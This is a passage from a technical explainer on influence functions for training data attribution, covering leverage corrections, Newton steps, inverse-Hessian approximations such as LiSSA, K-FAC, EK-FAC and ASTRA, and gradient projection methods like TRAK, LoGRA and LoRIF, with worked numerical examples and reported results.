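The mistake also affects estimates of leave-one-out values. For a query at x = 2 with a label of 2.3, the full model predicts 2.168 and has a squared error of 0.0173. Removing the third point lowers the error to 0.01, and removing the fourth raises it to 0.09. The exact values are therefore −0.0073 for the third point and +0.0727 for the fourth, while the influence estimates are −0.0079 and +0.0070. The estimates make the third point's harm look slightly larger than the fourth point's benefit, when the benefit is about ten times the harm. Most of the error in the fourth point's estimate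 comes from leverage, and the rest comes from the curvature of the query's loss.

A rank correlation can fail to show this at all. If we rank the four points by the signed change in θ instead of its size, both methods give the order third, first, second, fourth, and the Spearman correlation is 1. Hu and colleagues also conclude from their analysis of linear regression that influence estimates can correlate highly with the exact effects and still be misleading for extreme examples.

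### How an outlier can hide

Moving the fourth point farther out along the same line, to (40, 44), makes the influence estimate even less accurate. The estimate shrinks in magnitude from −0.0133 to −0.0002, while the exact change grows from −0.0842 to −0.0998. The point's leverage is now 1,600/1,603, and the estimate is more than 500 times too small.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found the same effect in a larger example. They drew 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), such as a typing error or a faulty instrument might produce. The fitted slope was almost exactly 1 with the outlier and close to −1 without it. They then used influence scores to look for the one point whose removal would lower the slope the most. An ordinary point had the top score, and the predicted slope without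 it was still positive, as refitting confirmed. The exact leave-one-out formula correctly identified the outlier.

They also prove a general version of this result. As a single point moves away from the rest in a fixed direction, with its label growing in proportion, its influence score tends to zero, though the scores of other points need not. In a three-point example with two parameters, the score of one ordinary point tends to 0.0178. The only assumption the proof makes about the other points is that they determine a unique fit without the outlier.

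Differences in leverage can also make the influence function misrank examples in less extreme data. Hu and colleagues consider a dataset in which all but two labels lie exactly on a plane. If those two examples differ in leverage, there is always a ratio between their errors at which the influence function fails to pick the most influential example. They prove this for a query that is a weighted average of the two examples. It also holds for a range of nearby queries, because small changes to the query don't change the ranking.

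The correction adds little computation, so there is little reason to use the uncorrected estimate for least squares. Once N⁻¹ is available, each leverage takes one matrix-vector multiplication. Computing all the leverages for n examples with d features therefore takes on the order of nd² operations, as does forming N.

### The Newton step

The exact formula requires a quadratic loss, whose Hessian is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, the Hessian depends on the predicted probabilities, which change with the parameters, and there is no general formula for the retrained model. The closest equivalent is a Newton step.

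At the full model's parameters, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the gradient of the loss on the remaining data is −gᵢ. Newton's method approximates that loss by a quadratic with the same gradient and Hessian and jumps to its minimum:

$$\theta_{-i} \approx \theta + H_{-i}^{-1} g_i,$$

where H₋ᵢ is the Hessian of the data left after the removal. The influence function is the same expression with H in place of H₋ᵢ. Removing an example takes away some of the curvature that holds the parameters in place, so they move further than the influence function predicts. For least squares, one Newton step gives the exact answer. For logistic regression, repeated steps can approach it as closely as desired.

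Suppose a logistic regression has only an intercept θ, so it predicts the same probability of spam for every email, and eight of its ten training emails are spam. The fitted probability is 0.8, so θ = log 4 = 1.386, and the Hessian is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6.

- Removing a legitimate email raises the probability to 8/9 and θ to log 8, an exact change of +0.693. The email's gradient is 0.8, so the influence estimate is 0.8/1.6 = +0.5. The nine remaining emails have a Hessian of 1.44 at the old parameters, and the Newton step is 0.8/1.44 = +0.556. A second step brings the total to +0.686.
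- Removing a spam email changes θ by −0.134. The influence estimate is −0.125 and the Newton step is −0.139, which is slightly too large.

The Newton step is closer in both cases, but it does not account for the change in curvature. As the predicted probability rises from 0.8 towards 8/9, the Hessian of the remaining emails falls from 1.44 to 0.89, so the parameters have to move further than the first step takes them.

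*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared the influence function and the Newton step with retrained logistic regressions. The Newton step was accurate on most of the datasets but had larger errors on one for predicting hospital readmission of diabetes patients. The influence function usually gave the right sign for the effect but underestimated its size.

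### Rescaled influence functions

A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of examples to be removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid most of that work by computing a Newton step for each example separately. The rescaled influence function is the Newton step for a single example and the sum of the individual steps for any set, which leaves out interactions between the examples.

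In logistic regression, each example contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Hessian. The algebra is then the same as for least squares, and the rescaled influence function is the ordinary one divided by 1 − hᵢ, with leverage

$$h_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i.$$

In the email example, the leverage is 0.16/1.6 = 0.1 for every email, and dividing the influence estimate of 0.5 by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 gives the Newton step of 0.556. Unlike in linear regression, the leverage depends on the model's predictions as well as the features. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so an example with very unusual features may still have low leverage.

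Without regularisation, and with more examples than features, the leverages in logistic regression again add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is about d/n. As a rough guide to when the correction matters, the influence function is typically about 1 per cent too small with 100 examples per feature and about 20 per cent too small with five.

### Tests on six datasets

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on six binary classification tasks. For the images, sounds and film reviews, they used a fixed, pre-trained neural network to turn each item into a list of features. For the emails, they used word counts. They then trained a logistic regression on the features, so that every retrained model reached a true minimum of the training loss.

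| Dataset | Task | Examples (n) | Features (d) | n/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 3.1 |
| CatDog | cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 4.7 |
| AutoTruck | cars or trucks | 9,600 | 2,048 | 4.7 |
| DogFish | dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.9 |
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 1.3 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film reviews | 40,000 | 512 | 78 |

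On the first five, they removed sets of 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training examples. Some sets were random, some contained examples with similar features, and some contained examples with large estimated influence. After each removal they retrained the model and measured the changes in the predicted probabilities on selected test examples, the loss on those examples, and the loss on the original training set.

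The rescaled estimates were more accurate on all five datasets and for all three measures. They were mostly close to the retrained results, though they had visible errors on ESC-50. The ordinary influence function's estimates were systematically too small.

As expected, accuracy depended on the ratio of examples to features. On random subsamples of IMDB, the two estimates were similar when examples far outnumbered features. With fewer examples, the influence function became much less accurate, while the rescaled version lost accuracy only on some subsamples.

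Regularisation also brings the two estimates closer together. A penalty on large parameters, ½λ‖θ‖², adds λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. This term stays the same whichever examples are removed, so a large λ reduces every example's leverage. On DogFish, the influence function was accurate only when regularisation was strong.

But strong regularisation also changes the model. In the four-point example, adding 81θ² to the sum of squared errors would cut the fourth point's leverage from 0.84 to 0.16 and the slope from 1.08 to 0.21. The influence function would then be fairly accurate, but the model would fit the data badly.

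Rubinstein and Hopkins used a very small λ of 10⁻⁵ for the datasets they added, which could have tilted the comparison because weak regularisation puts the influence function at a disadvantage. But for DogFish and Enron they kept the values that Koh and colleagues had chosen by cross-validation, and the influence function's estimates were too small there as well.

These results also help explain why influence estimates can rank effects accurately even when they are far too small. Koh and colleagues had found Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between influence estimates and the results of retraining, but could not explain why the ranking was so accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that most examples in those datasets had similar leverages. Dividing by similar numbers changes the scale of the estimates but not their order. On CatDog, however, some sets with larger influence estimates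 had smaller actual effects.

In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added one random test image from AutoTruck to the training set with the wrong label (in one case, a car labelled as a truck) and trained the model. They then estimated how much removing the image would change the model's log-odds for that same image, and retrained without it to check. Across repetitions with different images, the influence function tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled version came much closer.

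Leverage matters a great deal here because the removed example is also the query. A model with 2,048 features can partly fit one wrong label without changing many other predictions. The better it fits that label, the smaller the image's gradient becomes, and the less harmful the image appears when scored with an uncorrected influence function. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not recommend their method as a general defence against deliberate tampering, since they tested only this simple attack.

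### Error rates for logistic regression

The experiments show that the Newton step is more accurate, but not how its advantage depends on the amount of data. Earlier theory gave only loose bounds because it assumed that the curvature of the loss stays above some fixed positive value everywhere. Logistic regression violates this assumption because, as the parameters grow, the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1 and the curvature p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero.

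To bound the error of a Newton step, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, need the curvature only near the point where the step ends. In the email example, the gradient on the nine remaining emails is −0.129 after one step. The curvature is at least 0.88 within 0.15 of that point, so the minimum must lie within 0.129/0.88 = 0.147 of it. The actual distance is 0.138.

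They then work out the error rates when the n training examples are independent, their d features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the best parameter vector for the whole population has a length that does not grow with n or d. Both d and the number of removed examples, k, are much smaller than √n. The errors are distances between parameter vectors, and the rates ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

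| Examples removed | Newton step to retrained model | Influence function to Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| k at random | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| worst possible k | $(k^2 + kd)/n^2$ | $(k^2 + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

The rates are both upper and lower bounds, so they describe the actual size of the errors. When the distance in the last column is much larger than the Newton step's error, that distance is roughly the influence function's error.

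The Newton step is clearly more accurate than the influence function when the model has many more features than there are examples to remove. For a single example, its error is of order d/n², against d^(3/2)/n² for the influence function, so its advantage grows with the square root of the number of features. The Newton step is also more accurate for random removals when the removed examples far outnumber the features. For the worst possible removals of that size, both errors are of order k²/n², so the theorem does not show which method is more accurate.

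Removing one typical example moves the parameters by about √d/n. Relative to that change, the influence function's error is about d/n, the same as the average leverage, and the Newton step's is about √d/n. With a million examples and 100 features, these are roughly one part in 10,000 and one part in 100,000, so in the theorem's setting the ordinary influence function is already very accurate for a single typical example. Gaussian features also rule out the extreme outliers that caused problems earlier, because nearly all examples are about equally far from the centre.

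The rescaled influence function is nearly as accurate as the Newton step for the worst possible removals. When k of n examples are removed at random and k is large, it must also be multiplied by n/(n − k), because removing a random share of the data shrinks the whole Hessian by about that share. Rubinstein and Hopkins confirmed this on simulated data with 65,536 examples and 512 features, and on IMDB. For one example among thousands, the factor makes almost no difference.

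None of the six datasets in the 2025 tests meets the theorem's conditions. For example, CatDog has 2,048 features, while the square root of its number of examples is 98. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random removals still hold when k and d are a fixed fraction of n. For the worst possible removals, they expect an additional Newton-step error of k²d^(3/2)/n³, which arises when the removed examples all point in the same direction as one that remains.

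Their more general result also covers non-convex losses, but for these it guarantees only that some local minimum lies near the point the Newton step reaches. Retraining a neural network may lead to a different minimum.

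## Influence functions in neural networks: approximating the inverse Hessian

For a logistic regression with 100 parameters, the Hessian has 10,000 entries, and a laptop can invert it almost instantly. For a neural network with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries and would take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting a matrix with p rows takes on the order of p³ operations (Zhu and Cangelosi, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). Inverting the billion-row Hessian would therefore take about 79,000 years on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

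Computing an influence requires only the product of the inverse Hessian with a gradient, not the whole inverse. The formula multiplies the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training example's gradient, and the multiplication can start from either end. Starting from the query gives r = H⁻¹∇L(query), a vector with one number per parameter that is the same for every training example. Each example's value is then the dot product of r with its own gradient, divided by n. Starting from the training examples would require a new product with H⁻¹ for each one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes this choice of order as one of the main computational advantages over retraining.

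Two steps still take a lot of computation. One is finding r, known as an inverse-Hessian-vector product, and the other is computing the gradient of every training example, which requires a full pass through the data. Iterative solvers and Kronecker factoring make r practical to compute. Random projection shrinks the training gradients enough to store, so later queries can reuse them.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

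Even with unlimited computing power, the formula can fail because the Hessian has no inverse. A network with just two weights shows why. Suppose it predicts w₁w₂x, both weights are 1, and the only training example has x = 1. The loss is half the squared error. If the label is also 1, the fit is perfect and the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising one of the two weights slightly and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes their product, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. The influence function divides by the curvature, so here it would divide by zero.

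Consider a model that predicts a label by multiplying two weights, both currently equal to 1, with half the squared error as its loss. If the label is 1, the prediction is exact, but every entry of the Hessian is 1, so the matrix has no inverse. The loss has zero curvature in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other equally. If the label is 0, the weights have not finished training. The off-diagonal entries become 2, and the curvature in that direction becomes −1. The influence function assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the loss, but along this direction they are at a maximum. Large networks have directions of zero curvature because many settings of their parameters fit the data equally well, and directions of negative curvature because engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

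The curvatures along a matrix's natural, mutually perpendicular directions are its eigenvalues, and the directions are its eigenvectors. To get rid of negative eigenvalues, most methods replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian of a network is the sum of two terms,

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^{\top} C_i J_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k e_{ik}\, \nabla^2 u_{ik},$$

where uᵢₖ is the network's kth output on example i, Jᵢ describes how the outputs respond to the parameters, Cᵢ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and eᵢₖ is its slope. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is the first term alone. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their current values, and for the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues.

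In the two-weight network, every entry of G is 1, whatever the label. The discarded term is the prediction error times a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so it is zero when the label is 1 but not when the label is 0. The approximation is therefore best when the network fits its training data well.

G can still have eigenvalues of zero, in which case it has no inverse. Damping adds a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry, which raises every eigenvalue by λ. With λ = 0.1, the eigenvalues 2 and 0 in the example become 2.1 and 0.1, so the matrix has an inverse.

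The choice of λ affects low-curvature directions much more than high-curvature ones. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 10 falls by only 0.1 per cent. For a curvature of 0.001, it falls from 1,000 to 91. Directions with curvatures well below λ all get nearly the same multiplier, about 1/λ. One common rule sets λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, separately for each layer.

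These repairs also change what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped Gauss-Newton version approximates the effect of adjusting the trained network for the example. Unlike retraining from scratch, this adjustment includes a penalty that keeps the network's parameters and predictions close to where they were.

### Iterative solvers

Iterative solvers find r without storing G. Automatic differentiation, the software technique that computes gradients, can also multiply G by any vector directly. Each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and memory use grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

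Conjugate gradient is the standard solver for large systems of this kind. Writing v for the query gradient, it looks for the r that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top}(G + \lambda I)\, r - r^{\top} v,$$

because the minimum satisfies (G + λI)r = v. It chooses each step so that it does not undo the progress of earlier steps. This only works if the products are accurate, so every step needs a pass through the whole training set. Estimating G from small batches would be much cheaper, but the noise throws off the choice of steps.

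LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used, tolerates small batches. It starts from r₀ = v and repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1},$$

where G̃ is an estimate of G from one batch and α is a step size. With a single parameter, this is the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which replaces a division with repeated multiplication. After enough steps, αr_j is close to the r we want.

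The series can take many terms to converge. Suppose the curvatures, after damping, range from 9 down to 0.01, and the step size α is 0.1. A much larger step would make the series diverge in the direction of highest curvature. Two terms give 99 per cent of the answer where the curvature is 9, but the same accuracy takes about 460 terms where it is 0.1 and about 4,600 where it is 0.01. Real networks also have a wide range of curvatures, and LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for each query.

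Stopping the series early has much the same effect as extra damping. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that J terms give roughly the exact solution with 1/(αJ) added to λ. After 100 terms in the example, the extra damping is 0.1, ten times the smallest curvature. An engineer who chose a small λ would unknowingly get the effect of a much larger one.

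The neglected low-curvature directions affect the quality of attributions. On two small image-classification tasks, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues split the parameter space by curvature and computed influence scores from only part of it. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and the score kept rising as the solver reached flatter directions. A solver can therefore appear to have finished once the high-curvature directions have settled, even though its attributions are still improving.

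### Kronecker factoring, one layer at a time

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces G with a simpler matrix that takes little computation to invert. James Martens and Roger Grosse developed it in 2015 to speed up training. It treats each layer separately by setting to zero the entries of G that link weights in different layers.

A linear layer multiplies a vector a of M inputs by a P × M weight matrix W to produce s = Wa. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the gradient for the weight in row p and column m is δₚaₘ, so the gradient for the whole layer is the matrix δaᵀ.

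For language models and other networks that output probabilities through a softmax, G equals the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, we draw labels from the model's own predictions instead of using the true labels, compute the gradient for each, and average the products of all pairs of gradient entries. The entry linking weight (p, m) to weight (q, l) is the average of δₚδ_q aₘa_l. K-FAC assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs, so it can average them separately:

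$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_p \delta_q\, a_m a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[\delta_p \delta_q]\; \mathbb{E}[a_m a_l].$$

Let A be the average of aaᵀ and S the average of δδᵀ. The approximation to the layer's part of G is then the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, a large matrix that contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the query gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as W, the layer's part of r is simply

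$$S^{-1} V A^{-1}.$$

One layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has a 3,072 × 768 weight matrix. That layer's part of G has 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together have only 10 million. Inverting A and S takes on the order of M³ + P³ operations, compared with (MP)³ for inverting that part of G directly. Damping slightly complicates the algebra, but it is easy to include using the eigenvectors of A and S.

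The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Consider a layer with a single weight and two training examples, where the curvature is the average of δ²a². In one dataset, a and δ are both 2 for the first example and both 0 for the second, so the curvature is 8. In another, a is 2 and δ is 0 for the first example, while a is 0 and δ is 2 for the second, so the curvature is 0. K-FAC estimates 4 for both datasets, because it multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ², and both averages are 2.

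EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, measures the curvatures instead of multiplying averages:

1. Pass through the training data and compute A and S for each layer.
2. Find their eigenvectors, Q_A and Q_S.
3. Pass through the data again. Rotate each gradient into the new directions, as Q_Sᵀ(δaᵀ)Q_A, and average the square of each entry. This gives a matrix Λ with one curvature for every weight.
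4. For each query, rotate V in the same way, divide each entry by the corresponding entry of Λ plus λ, and rotate back.

In formula form, with entry-by-entry division,

$$r_{\text{layer}} = Q_S \left[ \frac{Q_S^{\top} V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda} \right] Q_A^{\top}.$$

A single weight has no directions to rotate, so EK-FAC gets the correct curvatures of 8 and 0. In a larger layer, EK-FAC corrects the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions but keeps the directions, which may be wrong.

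### How far EK-FAC scales

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC's estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's and took much less time to compute. However, the test measured accuracy against the penalised adjustment described earlier, so it did not measure how well either method predicts retraining.

Once EK-FAC has made r fast to compute, computing the training gradients takes most of the computation. The gradients are too large to store at this scale, so every batch of queries needs another pass through the candidate examples. Grosse and colleagues compressed the vectors r for many queries so that the queries could share one pass. Even then, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they may have missed passages more influential than the ones they found.

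They also left out the attention layers and analysed only the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of ordinary linear layers between them. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests this shortcut on a model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters, a quarter of them in attention layers. Leaving out the attention layers lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. In the same experiment, the Arnoldi method, which keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, gave poor estimates, although comparing each pair of examples took about 120 times as much computation as with EK-FAC.

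### Which approximation does the damage

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to compute the full Hessian, then applied the approximations one at a time. They trained the networks on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits and measured the LDS with about 5,000 retrained networks per setting. They also measured the numerical error of each approximate inverse by multiplying a vector by the inverse, then by the true Hessian, and comparing the result with the original vector.

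The table shows how much each of the four steps contributes to the total change between the full Hessian and K-FAC in an eight-layer network. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Step | Share of added error, 10 epochs | Share of lost LDS, 10 epochs | Share of added error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
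| Gauss-Newton to separate layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix added little numerical error but caused most of the drop in LDS. This fits the algebra, because the discarded term is proportional to the slopes of the loss and shrinks as the network learns. After 1,000 epochs, separating the layers was the most harmful step, although the differences between the methods were smaller by then.

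More accurate curvature generally went with a higher LDS, but a step's numerical error poorly predicted how much that step lowered the LDS. In deeper networks, every method scored lower and K-FAC's directions matched the true ones less well. The percentages may not carry over to language models, because Hong and colleagues used small networks without attention or convolutions, and a cut-off for small eigenvalues instead of damping.

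The mismatch in directions also weakens a theoretical argument for EK-FAC. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but their calculation assumes that EK-FAC has exactly the right eigenvectors and that only its eigenvalues are wrong. In a deep network, that assumption leaves out one of the main sources of EK-FAC's error.

The eigenvalue correction isn't always worth a second pass through the data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found no clear improvement from it when they used influence scores to search for relevant training sentences, and they settled on K-FAC. This doesn't contradict the digit experiments, because they compressed their gradients and were retrieving sentences rather than predicting a retrained model's outputs.

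### ASTRA: preconditioning the series with EK-FAC

EK-FAC's approximation is quick to compute but cannot be improved with more computing time, while LiSSA's keeps improving, but slowly. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combined the two methods in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner, a rough inverse that evens out the curvatures so that an iterative solver converges faster.

ASTRA starts with the EK-FAC estimate of r. Each step multiplies the current r by G̃ + λI, estimated from a small batch, and subtracts the query gradient v. The result shows how far r is from solving the equation. ASTRA passes this error through the EK-FAC inverse and subtracts a fraction of it from r:

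$$r \leftarrow r - \alpha\,(G_{\text{EK-FAC}} + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G + \lambda I)\, r - v\big],$$

where λ̃ is the preconditioner's own damping.

If EK-FAC's curvature estimates are within a factor of two of the truth in every direction, the solver's problem has curvatures between 0.5 and 2 instead of between 0.01 and 9. With a step size of 0.5 and no minibatch noise, about 16 steps would then remove 99 per cent of the error in every direction.

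In practice, the noise requires smaller steps. ASTRA used a step size of 0.01 in all four comparison tasks and usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The best step size for the ordinary series ranged from 0.01 to 1 across the same tasks, and a poor choice greatly reduced the LDS. ASTRA has to compute the EK-FAC matrices only once for all queries.

ASTRA improved the LDS over EK-FAC in almost every setting. The LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings with a single model, and often 0.6 when scores were averaged over models trained with different seeds. The largest gain was for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC needs additional assumptions to handle convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image.

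This is good evidence that inaccurate solutions for r caused some of the poor results that earlier papers attributed to influence functions. However, ASTRA doesn't reduce the computation needed for training gradients, because a search through the whole dataset still requires a gradient for every example.

### Random projection: TRAK, LoGRA and TrackStar

Storing training gradients avoids recomputing them, but a billion-parameter model would need four gigabytes for each example. Random projection shortens a gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, so each stored number is a random weighted sum of many gradient entries. The curvature matrix for the shortened gradients is also small enough to invert.

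TRAK, from Park and colleagues, turns a neural network into something close to the logistic regressions of the previous section:

1. Train several models, and repeat the next three steps for each.
2. For every training example, compute the gradient of the model's output, such as the log-odds of the correct class, instead of the gradient of the loss.
3. Project it to a vector φᵢ with k numbers. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ.
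4. For a query with projected gradient φ, score example i as φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted probability of example i's correct label.
5. Combine the results for the different models by averaging.

If the output were exactly linear in the parameters, the network would be a logistic regression with its output gradients as features. TRAK's score resembles the Newton step for that regression but leaves out the leverage correction and the weights p(1 − p). Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match the LDS of datamodels and was 100 to 1,000 times faster to compute.

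*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) explains theoretically where TRAK's errors come from when there are more examples than parameters. Treating the network as linear causes a large error, although very influential examples still stand out from those with little influence. Projection can add another large error, and with too few dimensions TRAK may no longer find the influential examples. Approximating leave-one-out within the linear model causes almost no error.

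### How many dimensions a projection needs

Researchers have often justified random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a modest number of dimensions roughly preserves the distances between vectors. But influence scores also involve the inverse Hessian, and dividing by a very small curvature can turn a small projection error into a large error in the score.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many dimensions the inverse requires in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*. Without damping, it requires at least as many dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix, which is the number of independent directions with any curvature. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is usually about the number of examples, so a large dataset would need very long vectors.

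With damping, the required number depends instead on the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j + \lambda},$$

where the σⱼ are the eigenvalues. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is well above λ and nearly 0 if it is well below. Suppose λ = 0.01 and a matrix has 10 eigenvalues of 1, 90 of 0.01 and 4,900 of 0.00001. Its rank is 5,000, but its effective dimension is about 60. To keep the error below a tolerance ε, the theory asks for a number of dimensions in proportion to d_λ/ε².

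In tests on three small image classifiers, a projection with 10 to 100 times as many dimensions as the effective dimension was enough to approach the best available LDS. More damping always makes projection easier because it lowers the effective dimension, but it also hides useful information about curvature. The LDS was usually highest at an intermediate damping λ. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest choosing λ first, using a large projection and some validation queries, and then the number of dimensions.

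Projection can also introduce error through the query gradient. If the curvature matrix is built from the training gradients, any part of the query gradient perpendicular to all of them contributes nothing to the exact score. After projection, that part may no longer be perpendicular to the training gradients, so it can affect the score. This error shrinks as the projection dimension grows.

### Projecting from both sides

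An ordinary projection matrix can be too large. One that reduces the gradient of a 3,072 × 768 layer in GPT-2 small to 36,864 numbers would have 87 billion entries. LoGRA, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the gradient in the shape of the weight matrix and multiplies it by a small random matrix on each side. The first reduces 3,072 rows to 384, and the second reduces 768 columns to 96. Together, the two matrices have 1.25 million entries.

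LoGRA makes one pass through the training data to compute a projected gradient for each example and layer. It stacks each layer's gradients into a matrix Γ and stores the inverse of ΓᵀΓ + λI. For a query, it multiplies the projected query gradient by this inverse and takes dot products with all the stored gradients. The matrix ΓᵀΓ uses the true labels, unlike the Fisher matrix in K-FAC. Grosse and colleagues warn that a matrix built from true labels has less favourable properties, but it takes little extra computation once the training gradients are available.

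According to Hu and colleagues, halving the error bound takes about four times as many dimensions with an ordinary projection but about sixteen times as many with a two-sided one, because each side has to be accurate on its own.

TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, also projects from both sides. It estimates the curvature from the gradients of both training examples and queries, then scales each corrected gradient to length 1, as Sindlinger and colleagues describe. The score is the cosine of the angle between two corrected gradients. This keeps a few examples with huge gradients from ranking near the top for every query, but the scores no longer estimate a change in loss. Two examples whose gradients point in the same direction get the same score, even if one would change the model far more than the other.

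*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) combines a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, EK-FAC and a low-rank projection of the gradients.

### LoRIF: storing less of each gradient

Stored gradients make queries much faster, but reading them from disk soon takes up most of the query time. In a test with GPT-2 small, 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds, about 96 per cent of which was spent loading gradients. Inverting the curvature matrix also limits the projection size, because doubling that size in both directions gives four times as many numbers per gradient and sixteen times as many entries in the matrix.

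LoRIF (Low-Rank Influence Functions) addresses both problems after a LoGRA-style projection. It approximates each projected gradient as uvᵀ, where u and v have c columns each. With c = 1, a 384 × 96 gradient takes 480 numbers to store instead of 36,864. The approximation works because the gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token in the text, and these matrices tend to be similar.

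For the curvature, LoRIF keeps only the r largest singular values of Γ, where r is now the curvature rank, and the corresponding directions. With the directions as the columns of a matrix V and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ, the damped matrix is approximately VΣ²Vᵀ + λI. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, gives

$$(V\Sigma^2V^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda} I - \frac{1}{\lambda^2} V \Big(\Sigma^{-2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} V^{\top}.$$

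The matrix in the middle is diagonal and has only r rows, so it is easy to invert. In a kept direction with σ² = 9 and λ = 1, the formula gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is the correct value, 1/(9 + 1). In every other direction it gives 1/λ, as if the curvature there were zero.

An influence score is then the dot product of two gradients, divided by λ, minus a correction for the r steepest directions. This calculation keeps the flat directions, which the Arnoldi method drops. That helps explain how a low curvature rank can work even though flat directions matter for the LDS.

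In the test that took LoGRA 211 seconds, storing rank-1 gradients cut the time to 11 seconds, and adding the low-rank curvature cut it to 7 seconds.

### What the speed costs in accuracy

The drop from 211 to 7 seconds compares both methods at the same projection size, where the rank-1 gradients are much less accurate. Even with the full curvature matrix, they gave an LDS of 0.187, compared with 0.312 for LoGRA. LoRIF needs a larger projection to match LoGRA's accuracy, which offsets some of the reduction.

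The table shows *LoRIF*'s results for GPT-2 small. Projection size is the number of entries in a projected gradient for the largest layers, and times are for a batch of 487 queries.

| Method | Projection size | Gradient rank c | Curvature rank r | LDS | Gradient storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 36,864 | full | 0 | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| LoGRA | 2,304 | full | full | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
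| LoGRA | 9,216 | full | full | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoGRA | 36,864 | full | full | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 9,216 | 1 | 2,048 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
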